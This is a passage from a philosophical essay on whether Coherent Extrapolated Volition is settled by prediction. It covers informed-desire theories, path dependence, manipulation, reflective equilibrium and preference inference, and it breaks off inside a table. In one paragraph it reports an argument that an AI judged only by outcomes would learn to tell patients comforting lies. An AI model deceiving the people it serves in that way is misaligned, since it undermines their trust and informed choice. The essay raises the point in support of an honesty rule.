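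Each of these additions answers a reasonable objection to the version before it, but together they raise the requirement from reading the warning on a drug to living many lives. They also produce someone whose needs differ from the original person's. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and wants a complicated problem to work on, which has little to do with a good life for the labourer. Railton avoids this by asking what the informed self would want the labourer to want. But his answer still depends on what it takes to be fully informed, and so does CEV's, even if CEV is only a procedure for finding out what is valuable.

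Sobel (2009) argues in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that the informed self should have experience as well as facts, because we should give authority to desires that people form when they accurately understand what an option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean the taster's palate between flavours, make sure he is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can see that these steps improve the test without having an answer in mind.

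The test works because eating one flavour doesn't change which flavours the taster likes. If the order of tasting affects his answer, the testers can treat the effect as noise and average it out. Norlin (1995), reviewing work by the philosopher Connie Rosati, points out that eating licorice ice cream doesn't give a person new tastes, whereas someone choosing between very different lives may be choosing which sensibilities to have.

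### The same fact in different forms

In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) objects that people can represent the same facts in many ways, and that these representations can affect their desires differently. If so, the question of what Denny would want after considering all the facts has no single answer until someone specifies how he should represent them.

Denny could read in a table that $10,000 would save several lives. He could look at photographs of the children, or spend a week on a malaria ward. He could also hear the piano in his own living room. Each of these would give him accurate information. He might still want the piano after reading the table, decide to donate after a week on the ward, and change his mind back after hearing the piano.

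Brandt and Railton ask for vivid information, but Denny can be vividly aware of both the children and the piano. Someone has to decide how long he spends on each. Dividing the time in proportion to their importance doesn't help, because he is still trying to work out how important each one is.

This matters for a machine that relies on prediction. In Arbital's version of the knowledge condition, people know everything the AI knows. But the AI's knowledge presumably consists of numbers in its own model, which would have no effect on Denny until the AI translated them into a form that a human brain can take in. Any translation Fred understands will do in the bleach case, but the choice of translation may determine the answer in Denny's.

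The AI could try every accurate form and act only where the results agree. This would settle the easy cases and perhaps many others, but not Denny's, where the results differ. Sobel's ice cream test suggests using whichever form gives the most accurate understanding, which rules out misleading forms. But Denny would learn more accurately how many children will die from a table, and what those deaths are like from a week on the ward. He could have both, but then the AI would again have to decide how much of each to give him.

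### Can one mind know what every life is like?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the full-information approach "unworkable". As Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain, his argument relies on the claims that a person must experience some lives to evaluate them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another in an unbiased way.

Norlin describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. To know the first from the inside, a woman has to notice how others feel, but to know the second she has to be someone who doesn't notice, so it is hard to see how the same person could learn what both are like.

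Living the two lives in sequence may not show her what both are like. If the sympathetic life comes first, she will know what she is ignoring during the obtuse one, and so will not experience it as an obtuse person does. If the obtuse life comes first, sympathy may come as a painful discovery about how she used to behave, which it is not for someone who has always had it.

Sobel thought forgetting was a more promising repair. The person would live each life with no memory of the others, then recover all the memories at the end. But he worried that remembering a life from a new point of view might be so unlike living it that she could no longer judge it fairly, and that the whole process might drive her insane. Programmers could require that she stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to her to speak for her would go mad.

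Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that a fully informed self, which she calls an "Ideal Advisor", could exist. In Norlin's summary, anyone able to appreciate two different lives fully would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own with which to prefer one. Murphy (1999) quotes a related point from Sobel, that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

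Rosati also argues that even if the advisor could exist, the actual person might not care what it wanted. Someone without empathy may be unmoved by the fact that an empathetic version of her would want her to be kinder, just as a person who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate lover would. In his 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati's related argument that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives and so ignore what they would like to become. He suggests counting people's ideals among those motives.

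Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. That seems fair, and there are several other replies on behalf of CEV.

*Tolerating mistakes.* *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument by the LessWrong writer gwern, identifies a premise that the judge of lives must never be wrong. Without that premise, it may not matter much that a forgetful judge sometimes contradicts itself. Requiring infallibility would also count against every other moral system, since cases that no computation could settle can arise under any of them. This is a good reply if there is a right answer for the judge to approximate, but it is less clear what a small mistake would be if the judge's verdict is what makes a life better.

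Gwern also reports an argument by Anton Tupa that a judge can assess a life without taking the point of view of the person living it. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky makes a similar suggestion, using heroin as an example. If he became an addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat the strength of that future craving as a reason to give him the drug. He would prefer a procedure that uses his current values to judge his possible future experiences, including how good it would be to satisfy desires he doesn't have yet. This procedure wouldn't require anyone to live through the possible lives, in any order.

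Yudkowsky admits that this moves the difficulty into the procedure, which now has to represent how a person cares about future selves without sharing their impulses. The heroin example also makes the proposal look easier than it is, because most of us already distrust the addict. Shemmer imagines a man whose informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. The man would think the convert had gone astray, and the convert would think the man was missing the most important thing in his life. Evaluating the conversion by the man's current values therefore favors his side of the disagreement.

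*Consulting many versions.* Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade in a "parliament". No version has to live every life, so none has to forget anything. The parliament also answers Sobel's objection that a person's informed views would differ from one time to another, producing "too many voices". Yudkowsky thinks only the available hardware limits the number of voices.

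The proposal does make the problem more manageable, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that no member would have the experience to compare all the lives. They also worry that if most of a person's possible lives would drive him insane, choosing members at random might produce "a vote by the mad". An AI could predict exactly which versions would go mad and how each would vote, but it would still need a rule for how strange a mind can become before it is excluded, and it couldn't get that rule from the votes.

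Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that the parliament doesn't resolve another of Sobel's worries. After experiencing far better lives, an informed self might see the actual person as we might see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and decide that the person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky suspects that this judgment comes from the human habit of feeling losses two or more times as strongly as equal gains. The habit already makes people's preferences inconsistent, so he expects that the AI would have to remove it anyway. He may be right that this is an improvement, but the resulting volition belongs to a mind that has gained information and also stopped reacting to losses as people do.

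### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith thinks philosophers ask for "full information" too casually. No human could hold every fact in mind. He imagines a version of himself who could, with a brain the size of a galaxy, and calls him "galaxy Joe".

Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world, in which complicated patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something Carlsmith has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says warily that it is a bit like happiness, and compares it to abstract jazz, but doesn't think it is conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but Galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

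In this story, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that created galaxy Joe. He wants to know whether galaxy Joe has found something precious that he can't yet see, or has turned into something alien. A better forecast can't help him, because he already has a perfect one. The paper *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind accounts like Railton's: the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends. Starting from Carlsmith's brain was supposed to ensure this, but after enough additions it may not. Carlsmith points out that one could also add knowledge to a dog until it had a mind the size of a galaxy, yet it would be strange to ask that mind whether to put the dog down.

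The obvious way to avoid galaxy Joe is to ask only for the relevant facts. Brandt counted information as relevant if thinking about it would make a difference to what the person wants or does. This excludes strangers' phone numbers but includes anything that affects us. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. By Brandt's test, what she would learn from the novel seems relevant because it would change her. She now considers the change brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would consider it insight. An AI could be certain that the novel would convert her without knowing whether an idealized version of her should read it.

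A programmer might exclude influences that would work whatever their content, such as an orator who could persuade her of anything. Carlsmith considers this test and finds that it excludes too much and too little. It would exclude people's attachment to their home towns, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The novel would pass the test, because it converts its readers through what it says.

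Norlin suggests defining full information as everything that a person is capable of knowing. This keeps the person human, but it also means that she can't know everything, so somebody has to choose what she learns. If she read 100 books a year for fifty years, she would finish 5,000, a small part of a large library. The AI could pick the 5,000 that would make her beliefs most accurate, but this standard isn't purely factual, because it depends on which subjects her beliefs should be accurate about. A list that taught her as much as possible about chimpanzees would differ from one that taught her about tax law, and might leave her with different views about keeping animals in cages.

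### Two years in opposite orders

Even if everyone agreed on which facts to provide and in what form, the order might matter. *Path dependence* means that a person's final values depend on the order or manner in which they encounter the same information and arguments. Ordinary lives seem full of it. For example, someone falls in love with a person who reads the Stoics, starts reading them too, and makes friends they would not otherwise have met. Carlsmith thinks idealized lives might be similar.

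Suppose that an extrapolation gives Fred two experiences: a year nursing his dying aunt and a year alone studying mathematics. Let *w* be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much he cares about looking after people, compared with making discoveries. He starts at 0.5, with no preference about which year comes first. His mind works as follows:

- If *w* is 0.5 or more, the year of nursing moves him deeply and raises *w* by 0.3, up to a maximum of 1. If *w* is lower, he finds the year a tiresome interruption, and *w* stays the same.
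- If *w* is 0.5 or less, the year of mathematics absorbs him and lowers *w* by 0.3, down to a minimum of 0. If *w* is higher, he finds the year lonely, and *w* stays the same.

| Order | Start | After one year | After both years | What Fred then wants most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing, then mathematics | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | To look after people |
| Mathematics, then nursing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | To prove theorems |

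More time wouldn't make the two Freds' ends converge, because further years of nursing would have no effect on the mathematician, nor would further years of mathematics affect the nurse. Neither Fred has to be wrong about the world. They can learn the same facts about illness and the same theorems, and where these facts serve as evidence, the order in which they learn them doesn't affect their final beliefs, as with the smell of chlorine and the warning label. Their ends can still differ, because each year changes *w* by an amount that depends on what *w* already is.

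Both Freds arguably still have something to learn. The nurse remembers mathematics as lonely, so he doesn't know what it is like for someone who loves it, and the mathematician has the same gap with nursing. The AI could tell each of them how he would have turned out in the other order. This might bring them to agree, and a perfect predictor would know if it did. But the nurse might instead feel lucky that his aunt fell ill when she did, and the mathematician might feel equally lucky about his year alone. To feel the other's enthusiasm himself, each would need the kind of mind that Sobel and Rosati doubted was possible.

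The perfect predictor therefore gives two results, both correct. It can add any number of other facts, such as that in real life the aunt would have fallen ill before Fred found time for mathematics, or that the mathematician would be slightly happier. These facts would rank the two Freds if the more natural order, or the happier result, were a better guide to what Fred wants. But the AI couldn't find out whether it is by predicting Fred more accurately.

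Averaging over the orders, as the ice cream testers do, would give a 50% chance of each result. This looks like Yudkowsky's spread, but it comes from counting each order once, not from quantum chance or a calculation too long to carry out. With ten experiences there would be 3,628,800 possible orders. The AI might go through them all and find that Fred becomes a nurse in 70%. If it gave more weight to orders that a human life could plausibly follow, the figure might be 40%, and somebody would have to decide which weights to use.

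Experiments on order effects can help us estimate how many real people resemble this Fred. If very few do, the problem will seldom matter in practice.

A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may just be incomparable, in the way that some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. This is a reasonable view of Fred's case, and it fits the predictor's report exactly. But an AI that is about to help him still has to choose whether to prepare him for nursing, prepare him for mathematics, or leave the decision to Fred as he is now, having had neither year. Its forecast supports each of these options equally well.

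## Thinking faster, becoming better and growing up together

The nurse and the mathematician know the same facts and want different lives. CEV's other conditions might narrow or widen this difference. Fred would also think for longer, become more like the person he wishes he were, and grow up alongside other people. An AI can forecast the results only after somebody has decided what the longer thinking, the better character and the company would be.

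### A year to think

"Thought faster" seems simple in Yudkowsky's banana example, where another week of thought replaces the elaborate rig with three ropes and a teddy bear. The man still wants the banana, and we can tell his thinking has improved because the new plan gets it with less trouble. Yudkowsky also allows for better brains, as long as they straightforwardly extend how the person already thinks.

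When people think about what to want, there is no independent fact to check the result against, and their state of mind starts to matter. In one of Carlsmith's cases, a boulder has trapped Ernesto, who will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He can't bring himself to do it, but he would want himself to if he could reflect without emotion. This suggests that extrapolated people should be calm. Denny's case suggests the opposite, since he would give up his piano for the malaria charity only if he pictured the lives at stake vividly enough to feel something.

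A programmer could decide that people should be calm about their own pain and moved by other people's deaths. Most of us would probably approve, but this is a moral view about which feelings should influence a choice. An AI could predict what Ernesto and Denny would each choose when calm and when moved, and all four predictions could be correct.

Somebody also has to decide what Fred will hear and read during his year of thought. In Arbital's description of CEV, people could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments. But many things could change Fred's mind in a year, and some of them wouldn't be arguments.

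### Telling persuasion from manipulation

Arbital addresses this by giving people time to consider more arguments "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". A list of everything that would change someone's mind might include a rotating spiral of pixels that happens to reprogram human brains. The extrapolation therefore has to include valid arguments and exclude "arguments that merely change our minds". Forecasting Fred's reaction isn't enough to tell the two apart, because he would change his mind in both cases.

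Nearly everyone would exclude the spiral. The novel that turns altruists into egoists is harder to exclude, because it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Carlsmith pairs it with a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in the machine regularly come to see that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals from it. Suppose a woman now cares more about friendship and achievement than about pleasure, and learns that the machine would change her priorities too. She may think of this as addiction, though Carlsmith stipulates that the machine's signals are not different in kind from those of travel, good food and falling in love. Someone who had never been in love might also have to experience it to know what they were missing.

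The AI can already predict correctly what the woman would say before and after an afternoon in the machine. Those predictions don't determine whether a year of careful thought about pleasure includes that afternoon, so the AI needs some other way to decide.

It could use the right answer as the standard wherever there is one. If an orator convinces Fred that two plus two is five, something has gone wrong, however reasonable the speech seemed to him. This would catch much manipulation, because many attempts to change people's values rely on false claims about the world. The standard doesn't help with the novel or the machine unless something other than people's reactions makes egoism or bliss right or wrong.

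The test of whether an influence would have worked whatever its content, which wrongly excludes people's love of their home towns and admits the novel, makes more sense for factual claims. Suppose the orator convinces 90% of his listeners when his claim is true and 90% when it is false. Then learning that he has convinced Fred should multiply our odds that the claim is true by

0.9 / 0.9 = 1,

which leaves them where they were. Being convinced by this orator is no evidence of anything. But the calculation needs a claim that is true or false independently of whether he convinces anyone. If there is no such truth about what Fred should value, then the orator's success can't fail to track it, and we need another reason for objecting to him.

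Another possibility is to exclude anything dishonest. Kazeev and Phan want AI systems never to assert what they represent as false, even when a lie would benefit the listener. They point out that an AI judged only on results would discover such lies, since patients stick to a treatment better when they overestimate how well it works. Their rule would be a useful restriction on how an AI presents arguments to an imagined Fred. However, the AI could still choose its framing, its emphasis and the order of information, just as an honest doctor can. In Denny's case, those choices could determine whether he buys the piano. The rule would also permit the novel, since it involves no lying.

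We could instead let people refuse an influence in advance. The altruist wouldn't agree to read the novel if she knew what it would do to her, and the woman who values friendship might decline the machine. This respects their present values, but it would also let a bigot refuse to meet the people he despises because he has heard that such meetings change minds. Fred might refuse an education that would make him lose the beliefs of his island. CEV was meant to help people outgrow their mistakes, but people would often refuse to hear whatever would correct those mistakes.

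Asking for approval afterwards has the opposite weakness, because thorough enough brainwashing would also pass the test. Its victims would be grateful for it, just as the egoist is glad to have read the novel and the machine's users are glad to have tried it.

Perhaps an influence is legitimate if it would still work on someone who understood how it worked. This test plausibly rules out the influence on Betty, in Carlsmith's example, who feels passionately about a cause only because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. If she realized this, she would drop the cause. The test works well for influences that depend on ignorance. But the machine's users could know all about reward signals and still prefer bliss, and a spiral that acted directly on the brain might work just as well on a neuroscientist.

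These tests often give the same result. They all allow an honest conversation about what revenge does to civilizations, if the person who wants revenge on the Capulets is willing to have it. They give different results for the novel, which would fail the test of advance refusal and pass the test of honesty. An AI could apply any of the tests by forecasting, because questions such as "would she have refused in advance?" have factual answers. But a programmer who picks one of them decides whether the altruist's extrapolated self reads the novel, and so perhaps whether that self is still an altruist.

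### Simplicity against intuition

Even without manipulation, people can respond differently to the same good arguments. Carlsmith's example, Giovanni, holds three views that can't all be right. He thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

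If Giovanni thought more, he would see that he has to give up one of his beliefs. In Carlsmith's version, he would give up the claim that the cases are alike. But he could also become consistent by deciding that he mustn't buy suits, or (less attractively) that he may let the child drown.

Philosophers call the end point of this kind of adjustment *reflective equilibrium*. A person compares judgements about particular cases with general principles, and revises whichever seem less secure until they fit together and stay that way. Arbital credits the idea to John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, and calls it one of the closest forerunners of extrapolated volition. The process reasonably describes how careful people think about ethics, but to run it on Giovanni, an AI needs to know how much weight he should give to a simple principle when it conflicts with his judgements about cases.

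Suppose Giovanni has ten firm intuitions about when people must help others. A simple principle, that he must give up a luxury whenever doing so would save a life, agrees with seven of them. A more complicated principle agrees with nine, because it makes exceptions for distance, for how many other people could help, and for how much he has already given. Score each principle by the number of intuitions it matches, minus a penalty λ for each clause. The simple principle has one clause and the complicated one has four, so their scores are

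7 − λ and 9 − 4λ.

The two scores are equal when λ = 2/3. If λ is 0.5, the scores are 6.5 and 7, so Giovanni accepts the exceptions and can buy his suit. If λ is 1, the scores are 6 and 5, so he accepts the simple principle and sends the money to the charity. He has the same intuitions and has thought of the same principles in both cases.

Nobody reasons with such a formula, but any process that ends in a definite answer has to settle how much weight to give simplicity. The AI could use the weight Giovanni gives it now. λ would then be one more fact about him to discover, but his present habits of thought would become the standard for how he ought to think, even though "thought faster" was supposed to improve them.

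A better idea may be to take the weight from fields where people can check their answers. Scientists face the same trade-off when they fit a curve to measurements. A curve with enough bends will pass through every point, but it will usually predict new measurements badly because it has fitted the errors too. Scientists can hide half the data, fit curves to the rest using different penalties for complexity, and see which penalty leads to the best predictions of the hidden half. Arbital's example of the physicists who disagree about the electron relies on something similar, since the AI they could both accept starts with a preference for simple hypotheses. If these standards work for electrons, they may also work for Giovanni's suit.

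Carlsmith answers that simplicity is justified in science because it has helped people find the truth. If there is no independent truth about what Giovanni should value, simplicity can't be justified in the same way there. He could reason about values completely differently from how he reasons about physics, and his success in physics wouldn't show that he was making a mistake. This seems correct, given the assumption that there is no such truth. Someone who thinks there are independent moral truths could still argue that we should look for them with our best methods, but would need some reason to expect those truths to be simple.

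An AI could set the weight λ in a factual way by holding back some of Giovanni's intuitions, as scientists hold back some of their data, and finding which λ best predicts them. But this would find the principle that best describes the intuitions he has now, and reflective equilibrium is supposed to let him reject some of those. If he excuses himself from helping distant children only because he can't see them, the principle that best predicts his excuses isn't obviously the one he should adopt.

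Logic carries over from mathematics to ethics more easily, since we can see the problem with circular preferences without a theory of value. Carlsmith's Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Suppose she has a ticket to Los Angeles and will pay $10 for any swap she prefers. She swaps it for San Francisco, then for New York, then for Los Angeles again, and ends up with the same ticket and $30 less.

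Carlsmith imagines someone whose preferences among New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles form a circle, and supposes that on reflection she would rank the cities in that order. But she could escape the circle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each choice would put a different city first. She can't consistently keep all three preferences, but mathematics doesn't determine which one she should give up. Carlsmith also asks why consistency should be able to eliminate her other values instead of being one value among them, although he thinks there is more to say in its favour.

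Arbital discusses someone with circular preferences about pizza toppings, and suggests working out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer would vary wildly with the wording of the explanation, the AI could fall back on something less ambitious, such as letting them choose their own toppings. The example shows that a complete forecast can still need a further rule, since the AI would know exactly how the answer varied with the wording and would use that knowledge only to decide to fall back.

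### Fred's wish to kill Steve

Yudkowsky explains "were more the people we wished we were" with a story about murder. Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. Asked why, he replies that Steve hurts other people and that somebody has to stop him. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind, and predict how it would develop, would find the following:

- Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and the talk of protecting people is a rationalization.
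- Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
- He hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone. His wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he realized that celestial beings are a myth.
- If his hatred diminished, he would reject the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it.

Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve. He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation, meaning that Fred would need a lot of persuasion before he agreed. Everything on the list is a fact about Fred or a forecast of how he would change. The conclusion may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the list alone.

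Fred's trouble is partly a factual mistake about himself, since he doesn't realize that hatred is behind his plan. Arbital has a gentler example of someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does so out of kindness. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Fred already believes that nobody should kill out of hatred, so he too might drop his plan once he recognized his motive. In that case, "knew more" would be enough, and the AI wouldn't have to imagine him with a different character.

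But Fred might read the printout and reply that he does hate Steve, that Steve deserves it, and that he was wrong to be so squeamish about hatred. A person can learn the truth about his motives and decide to keep them. Yudkowsky asks not only what Fred would think if he knew the truth, but also what he would think if he hated less. These are different changes, and an informed Fred who still hates Steve might not agree with a Fred whose hatred has faded.

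The AI could also do the reverse, leaving Fred's hatred alone and weakening his belief that hatred is a bad reason to kill. This Fred might carry out the murder and feel ashamed only of having hesitated. That forecast could be just as accurate as the forecast of a horrified Fred.

Yudkowsky compares Fred's horror to his regret on finding that the diamond was in the other box. He suspects we would see the two as much the same if people routinely modified themselves. But no true statement about the boxes would make Fred glad to have chosen the empty one. His character can change for better or worse, and he will disown his former self either way, so predictable regret can't show which change is the improvement.

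The obvious reason to reduce the hatred and keep the belief is that Fred wants to be free of hatred. This is a second-order desire, or a desire about which desires to have. Harriet has one too, about her sadism. She wants her co-worker to suffer and also wants to stop wanting this. Carlsmith asks why second-order desires should take priority, when both of Harriet's desires are just things she wants.

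One answer is that Harriet has taken a side. Her wish to be rid of her sadism towards her co-worker is an attitude to the sadism itself, so it is the closest thing we have to her own verdict on the conflict. If the AI ignored it, somebody else would have to decide which of her desires to keep. This is a good reason to pay attention to second-order desires, but it is less clear that they should always override first-order ones.

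A woman might love to paint but wish she could lose interest in it and spend her evenings on something useful, because she grew up among people who taught her that painting is self-indulgent. An AI that always favoured second-order desires would extrapolate her into somebody who doesn't paint. Many of us would think her mistake is wishing to stop.

Yudkowsky's treatment of Fred contains a partial reply. Before accepting Fred's wish, the AI checks that it would survive if he stopped believing the myth about celestial beings, and that it would grow stronger as he matured. The painter's wish might fade once she understood where it came from, and then it would lose its claim to overrule her love of painting. This would be an improvement on obeying second-order desires unchecked. But it means that a wish gets its authority at least partly from lasting, and hatred can last too. If Fred's hatred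 of Steve and his wish to be free of it would both survive thirty years of learning and thought, the check wouldn't settle which to follow.

Yudkowsky accepts that the condition can increase an extrapolation's spread, because someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be may be uncertain about millions of other decisions. It can also reduce the spread, as in his example of someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. If both of Fred's attitudes last, however, the AI would still need a rule for weighing them, even though it would know how strong each was in every year of his life. Its uncertainty wouldn't come from quantum chance or from a lack of information or computing power.

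It is also unclear how far to reduce the hatred. If Steve really does hurt people, some of what Fred feels may be the anger that leads him to defend his neighbours. If Fred could no longer get angry with anybody, he might let Steve keep hurting them. Fred's hope of becoming a being of pure energy probably doesn't determine how much of this anger to keep.

Yudkowsky considers a suggestion to avoid these difficulties by extrapolating people's compassion and leaving out their hatred. He asks where the person suggesting this got the idea that compassion is good and hatred bad. It came from a human mind, so an extrapolation of human minds can find it there, and the programmers don't need to write a list of approved emotions. He distinguishes what is "human", or what we are, from what is "humane", or what we wish we were. His argument against such a list is strong, but the programmers still have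 to decide that people's opinions of their own hatred count for more than the hatred does. Arbital briefly acknowledges this problem, noting that greater self-control raises questions about "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts".

### Which company to grow up in

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for extrapolating people together. One is realism, since people influence each other. The other is that society contains forces that make people nicer, and the extrapolation ought to include them. He adds that CEV may judge some of the ways ideas spread to be "not worth extrapolating", such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

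These reasons can conflict. A realistic forecast of fifty years of human company would presumably include a lot of trash-talk television and false news. Kazeev and Phan cite research which found that falsehoods spread farther and faster online than the truth because people were drawn to their novelty, not because automated accounts passed them on. An AI that left out such influences would describe a society better than ours in some respects but less like the one we would really have. We may well prefer its results, but not because they are more accurate.

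The choice of society can make a large difference even if everybody in it is honest. Suppose three people rate how wrong it is to keep chimpanzees in cages, on a scale from 0 to 100, and start at 0, 30 and 90. In each of the societies below, each person listens to the others once and then adopts a weighted average of the three opinions.

| Society | Weights on the three opinions | Shared opinion afterwards |
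|---|---|---|
| Everyone speaks for equally long | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 40 |
| The person at 90 presents a popular television programme | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 75 |
| The person at 0 presents the programme | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 12 |

All three societies reach complete agreement, and an AI could forecast each outcome exactly. But if it reported that people who had grown up together would rate the cages at 75, that would be true only of those who had grown up with that television programme. Equal speaking time is not obviously neutral either, because it would give someone who had studied chimpanzees for thirty years the same time as someone who had never seen one, and we might reasonably want the others to listen more to the person who had studied them.

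Real societies differ in far more ways than this. Someone has to decide how many people take part, whether they can leave, what happens to liars, and whether anyone is rich enough to buy influence over the media. Carlsmith notes similarly that people who propose idealizing a person by running many copies of them, who argue, trade, bet and vote, rarely describe the rules in detail. Presumably they mean the best rules for a debate about values, but he doubts that anyone could identify them without already relying on some values.

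Carlsmith explores the idea with a ghostly version of himself that has unlimited time and can visit any part of history. The ghost can make copies of itself, bring in other people and build a whole civilization. When one copy tries out a risky change to its own mind, a crowd of others watches in case something goes wrong. This seems wise, but the watchers would face the same problem as the programmer who has to decide about the egoist novel, because an explorer who comes back with strange new values may have discovered something or lost their mind. Carlsmith finds that he would trust the ghosts' early reports but become less confident as they grew harder to understand.

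"Grown up" also suggests that each person was going to become a particular adult. Yudkowsky doubts this in the case of babies. The idea that a baby should become an ordinary human being comes from its parents, and in a sense from its genes, but he doesn't think it is in the mind of a six-month-old. If an AI extrapolated only the baby's own wishes, it might produce a kind of super-infant with no interest in human life. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a terrible mistake to divert babies in this way, though he allows that a later civilization might disagree. His view is easy to share, but it means that other people have to supply the direction in which the baby grows. The AI therefore can't work out how the baby would grow up until somebody has specified who those people are and what influence they have.

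Yudkowsky wants the extrapolated people to judge which social influences to count, so that the programmers don't have to. But the AI must first extrapolate those people in some society. They may grow up to be fans of the trash-talk show and vote to keep it if the AI includes it, or never miss it if the AI leaves it out. Both societies could approve of how they were formed, and the programmers would still have picked the one that the AI started with.

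### What an AI's makers can check today

Kazeev and Phan argue that part of CEV has a firmer basis than this. They call their fixed standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness a floor. In their view, "if we knew more, thought faster" already assumes accuracy and competence, so those two standards are "CEV's machinery made explicit". Developers can check an AI's accuracy and competence now, whereas nobody can check what an idealized humanity would want.

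For accuracy, they propose forecasting scores and tests of calibration. When a well-calibrated AI is 80% confident in its claims, about 80% of them turn out to be true. For competence, they propose choosing a measure of success in advance and checking the results, such as whether a planned business is viable or what happens to patients after medical advice is given. Asking people whether they liked the advice would be a poor substitute, because non-expert raters tend to reward fluent, confident, long answers and can accept a legal answer that an expert would reject.

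This does support a factual core in CEV. If an extrapolated Fred still believes in celestial beings or makes mistakes in arithmetic, the AI hasn't carried out the instruction to imagine him knowing more and thinking better, and we can see this without taking a view about values. An AI that fails such tests today shouldn't be extrapolating anyone. The tests would also expose persuasion that depends on false claims, which may be most of the manipulation people encounter.

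But the core is less than half of CEV. The tests measure what the AI knows and how well it reasons, and an AI with perfect scores would still have to decide whether Denny sees the table or the malaria ward, and whether the altruist reads the novel. The tests also don't cover the conditions on character and company. Kazeev and Phan don't claim that they do, and they accept that substantive values, such as views about gender roles, have no external benchmark. They also grant that committing to external benchmarks is a choice that belongs to a particular tradition, although they think AI developers have already made it in practice.

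Another difficulty is that we can measure competence only once we know what somebody is trying to achieve. Kazeev and Phan give the example of advice about education, which one could judge by its effect on people's earnings, their autonomy or the cohesion of their society. They answer that the user's goal determines the measure, and that where people dispute the goal, choosing one is a legitimate trade-off between values. That answer works for an AI advising a student who knows what she wants, but not for one extrapolating her volition to find out what her goals should be. The second AI might predict correctly that one school would make her richer and another more independent, but it would have no agreed measure of which choice was more competent.

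## Reading a volition off the predicted mind

Suppose the programmers have settled every question about the conditions, and the AI can perfectly predict what Fred's extrapolated self would do and feel in any situation, and how he would answer any question. The AI still has to turn these predictions into a volition. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky describes building an accurate model of how a person makes decisions, and then asks, "What should the AI do with this predictive model, though?"

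He compares the problem to writing a chess program. Telling the program to make good moves, or wise moves that it won't regret, doesn't help. It needs a test for whether it has won in a given position. Similarly, the programmers in CEV need a reading rule *R*, because many things are true of the extrapolated Fred and only some of them could be his volition.

Arbital's example of someone with circular preferences about pizza shows how one person can have more than one candidate volition. A helper could offer all the toppings at once and see which one they take, or could measure their brain chemistry and serve whichever they would enjoy most. The two methods might pick different toppings. Arbital accepts enjoyment as a guide here, but not as a reason to serve pepperoni to a vegetarian who would like its taste best. That seems right, but the helper couldn't learn this by measuring the vegetarian's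 enjoyment more accurately.

### One set of choices, three sets of wants

Perhaps the AI should infer what Fred wants from what he does. Economists often work out preferences from choices, and computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to work out goals from behaviour. Yudkowsky's glass of bleach example requires something similar, because an AI can't replace Fred's beliefs with better ones until it has separated them from his values.

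Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour is enough for this. They describe a person in three parts. The *policy*, π, gives the person's action in every situation. The *reward function*, *r*, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. The *planner*, *p*, is whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The planner takes the reward function as input and produces the policy, so

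*p(r)* = π.

The AI can observe or predict π, but it has to work out both *p* and *r*.

Suppose that the extrapolated Fred can open the chimpanzees' cages or leave them shut, and can spend the evening with friends or alone. He opens the cages and sees his friends. Each planner below, with its own reward function, produces exactly those actions:

| Planner | How it chooses | Reward for opening / leaving shut | Reward for friends / alone | Predicted actions |
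|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Opens cages, sees friends |
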